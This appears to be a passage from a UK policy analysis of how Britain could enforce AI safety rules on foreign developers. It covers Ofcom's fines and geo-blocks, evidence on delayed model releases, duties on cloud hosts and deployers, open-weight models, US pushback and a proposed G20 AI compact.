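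Large companies have also tended to fight Ofcom in British courts instead of ignoring it. In February, Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X for detailed figures on how they moderate content. X said answering would cost it millions of pounds. The companies lost their High Court challenge on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, but Meta was still waiting for a ruling on how Ofcom calculates fees and potential fines. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, said Meta was engaging with the regulator "despite suing us three times". An AI regulator would need a large legal budget for such cases. Cheshire said two Ofcom lawyers were facing 50 from the companies.

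### Unpaid fines that still changed behaviour

Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, said in late October that nine of the 11 companies it had fined had introduced protections or withdrawn from the UK. Four had left, four had put protections in place and one had done both, according to LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*. On 20 October she had counted three services still available without protections, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*, so the position of one company is unclear.

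By early December, Ofcom had fined four more pornography providers a total of £875,000, and all their sites had blocked UK users, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*. Ofcom accepts this kind of "geo-block" as a way to protect people. It turns away visitors whose internet addresses appear to be British. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* reports that another seven sites blocked the UK after Ofcom staff contacted them.

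Many larger sites have stayed and complied. Nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK now have age checks, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*. Other countries have introduced similar laws, so the checks are not all due to Ofcom. Byrne says that only four of roughly 200 American platforms that Ofcom targeted have refused its orders, and that all four are his clients. Some of the others may not have replied, since City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine* reported that some companies had yet to engage with Ofcom.

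A geo-block would be much less useful against some AI risks than others. It would protect most British users from a chatbot that encourages self-harm. But criminals abroad could still use a blocked model to hack into British hospitals' computers. If the UK drove the developer away, it would lose its influence over the company without removing that danger.

### Would developers leave?

Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of £10 billion a year and makes 4% of it, or £400 million, in the UK. A £1 billion fine would equal two and a half years of its British revenue. If the company had no British assets, it would be cheaper to leave and refuse to pay. But it would be foolish to give up £400 million a year in revenue to avoid spending £5 million a year on giving testers access. The British market therefore gives a developer much more reason to accept a moderate duty than to pay an enormous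 fine.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* offers some evidence on how developers have responded to existing rules. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, checked which had reached the EU and the UK later than the US or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

Smith used this study's figures, 7% for the UK and 11% for the EU, to warn against the Cyber Bill's AI clause. Meta had the highest rates, delaying or withholding about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU. But British users never had to wait for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The study found no delays for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

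The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both places. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power. Data protection law seems to have been the biggest obstacle, particularly its rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model, although Euronews (2026) listed the Act among the most commonly cited reasons Europeans get new technology late. The Act's duties on model developers had applied for only ten months of the study, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

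Public sources do not always reveal a company's real reasons, and a company that dislikes a law has an incentive to blame it for a delay. The study has not been formally peer reviewed. Most of the delays it attributes to regulation were about personal data, so they are weak evidence of how a company would react to questions after an accident.

The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. The researchers think this is because the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. A British AI regulator could therefore reduce delays by explaining early what it expects. The researchers also suggest that American national security controls may now be a bigger barrier to Europeans than regulation is.

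### Offices, customers, computers and contracts

The UK can put pressure on a foreign developer through people and companies that it can reach more easily.

The UK could enforce rules on a foreign developer through its staff or representatives in the country. A foreign manufacturer must appoint a "UK Responsible Person" before it sells medical devices in Great Britain, and an AI Act could require something similar. The Online Safety Act also allows senior managers to be prosecuted when their company ignores a demand for information. A similar power over AI developers would give an executive in London a good reason to comply with such demands. But a sales manager in the UK might have no access to a model in San Francisco, and prosecuting her would not get the model tested.

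The UK may find it easier to enforce rules on cloud companies than on developers based abroad. Many British businesses get models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which have data centres, customers and public contracts in the UK. Parliament could forbid these companies to supply a model that the regulator had suspended. The government could also refuse to buy the model, though that would matter only to a developer that wanted government work. Neither measure would stop a developer from training models in a foreign data centre.

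A court can cut a service off more directly. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask for an order that makes payment companies or advertisers stop dealing with a site, or makes internet providers block it. A payment order could hurt a chatbot company that lives on subscriptions. But Ofcom must show that the company is still breaking its safety duties, and it cannot get an order just because a fine is unpaid. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could:

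- allow orders for unpaid fines alone
- allow them against services that have left the UK but could easily return
- lower the level of evidence needed for an urgent order
- make clear that an order can be extended to copies of a blocked site

Byrne says that 4chan would accept being blocked, and that people can easily get round a block with a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. A bank would be less willing than a 4chan user to defy a court order that way. The larger problem is that ministers would hesitate to cut off a model that a bank or hospital might depend on, and the developer would know that. A regulator could more believably threaten to suspend only a company's newest model and leave the older ones running.

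### Models that anyone can download

People in Britain can use an open-weight model even if its developer has no office, customers or bank account there. Nobody can recall the model after its release, and users can get round its built-in safeguards, including by training it further, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns. A fine or geo-block imposed after release would do almost nothing about existing copies.

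A developer abroad may offer a model on its own servers shortly before publishing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and made it available this way on 16 July 2026, then published the weights 11 days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The AI Security Institute could have used those days to test the model as a customer. If it had found a serious danger, it could have warned British companies, but no British regulator could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights.

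The UK could still regulate companies that host open-weight models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, loading it would take about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so most people would have to run it on somebody else's computers. Tech Policy Press' *US governments AI risk review should apply to open weight models* argues that American law could apply to download sites such as Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and that a ban would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary businesses. A British law could require hosts to remove any model that fails a safety test and to keep records of customers who rent enough computing power to run one.

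Smaller models are harder to control. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released six smaller versions. Some can run on a laptop, so people can use them without going through a cloud company.

The law could also put duties on businesses that deploy open-weight models. They might have to test a model for its intended use, limit what its agents can access and report serious incidents. They should also have to know which model they are using, which isn't always obvious. In November, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives published an investigation of how American companies use Chinese models. They found that the company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, had built its main model on one of Moonshot's, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems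 and high-risk infrastructure.

Britain could set safety conditions for using AI models in water companies or hospitals, wherever the models were developed. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' warning about relying on deployers also applies here. A small clinic cannot test a model for hidden hacking abilities, so the institute would have to publish test results that the clinic could use. A criminal who runs the model on his own computer abroad will ignore these duties.

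### Objections from Washington

The US government may treat a British penalty on an American company as an attack on American business. City AM reported that Vice-President JD Vance has criticised foreign attempts to regulate American platforms. The US can also pressure other governments into backing down. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

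The US Congress is considering two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, that would let Americans sue foreign regulators over censorship orders. Byrne, who is campaigning for the GRANITE Act, says the bills would remove the sovereign immunity that protected Ofcom from 4chan (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*). It is unclear whether an order to withhold an AI model would count as censorship, but a developer could argue that a model's answers are speech.

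Britain passed this kind of law itself, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, after American courts applied US competition law to British companies. The Act stops British courts from enforcing certain foreign judgments and lets ministers forbid people in the UK from complying with some foreign demands.

A similar American law on AI could hinder UK enforcement more than lawsuits would. If it became illegal for OpenAI to give a foreign government a model before release, a UK law requiring that access would force the company to break one country's law or the other's. OpenAI would almost certainly follow the American law. The UK could then fine the company or suspend its service, but it still wouldn't get the model. In September, a White House request briefly had much the same effect without a law.

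Not all American governments object to AI rules, though. California and New York have their own laws, and if the UK copied definitions from them where it could, companies would find it harder to complain about the cost of complying.

### What the Manchester Compact could add

Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact could get help from governments that have powers the UK lacks, including those of the United States and China, which are both G20 members. If a Chinese developer were about to publish a model that could take over a hospital's network, the Chinese government could stop it, but the UK government could not. A promise by each government to have such models tested before an irreversible release would therefore be one of the most useful commitments in the Compact. Burnham's four guardrails mention independent checks, but not open-weight releases specifically.

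Countries could also share the work of testing. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham is offering other countries the institute's expertise. On 10 November the Australian government said it would require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has suggested developers training abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. A developer could then do one thorough test instead of a slightly different one for every country.

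The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block the Compact or insist on weaker wording. The United States could also weaken an agreement after endorsing it, as it did with the global minimum tax on large companies. G20 leaders endorsed the tax in October 2021, and the UK's first rules took effect at the end of 2023. But the United States did not adopt the rules, and in June 2025, after Congress threatened a retaliatory tax, the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from important parts of them. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out most of the leading AI companies.

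Even so, an agreement without the United States could be worth having. The UK, the EU and Australia together make up roughly a fifth of the world economy. A developer might give up British customers to avoid a safety rule, but it would be much less willing to give up all three markets.

Some commentators think Britain could gain more influence of its own. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough suggesting that Britain build on open-weight models and greatly expand its data centres. That would probably take much longer than the one-year G20 presidency.

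The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is right that ministers should not wait for the G20 before acting at home, because they can impose duties on British hosts and deployers, or on Google DeepMind in London, without Trump's consent. Ministers would also need a domestic law to make companies follow the Compact. If they began drafting it only after the Manchester summit, Britain could be years late in carrying out its own agreement.

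An early law carries some risks. The Compact might define an incident differently, and companies would have to change their reporting systems twice. Ministers could reduce that burden by putting the duty to report in the Act and the definitions in regulations, which are easier to amend. A new law might also annoy the US government during the negotiations. That is a reason to start with incident reporting, which American states already require, and to leave more contentious powers, such as blocking a release, for later.
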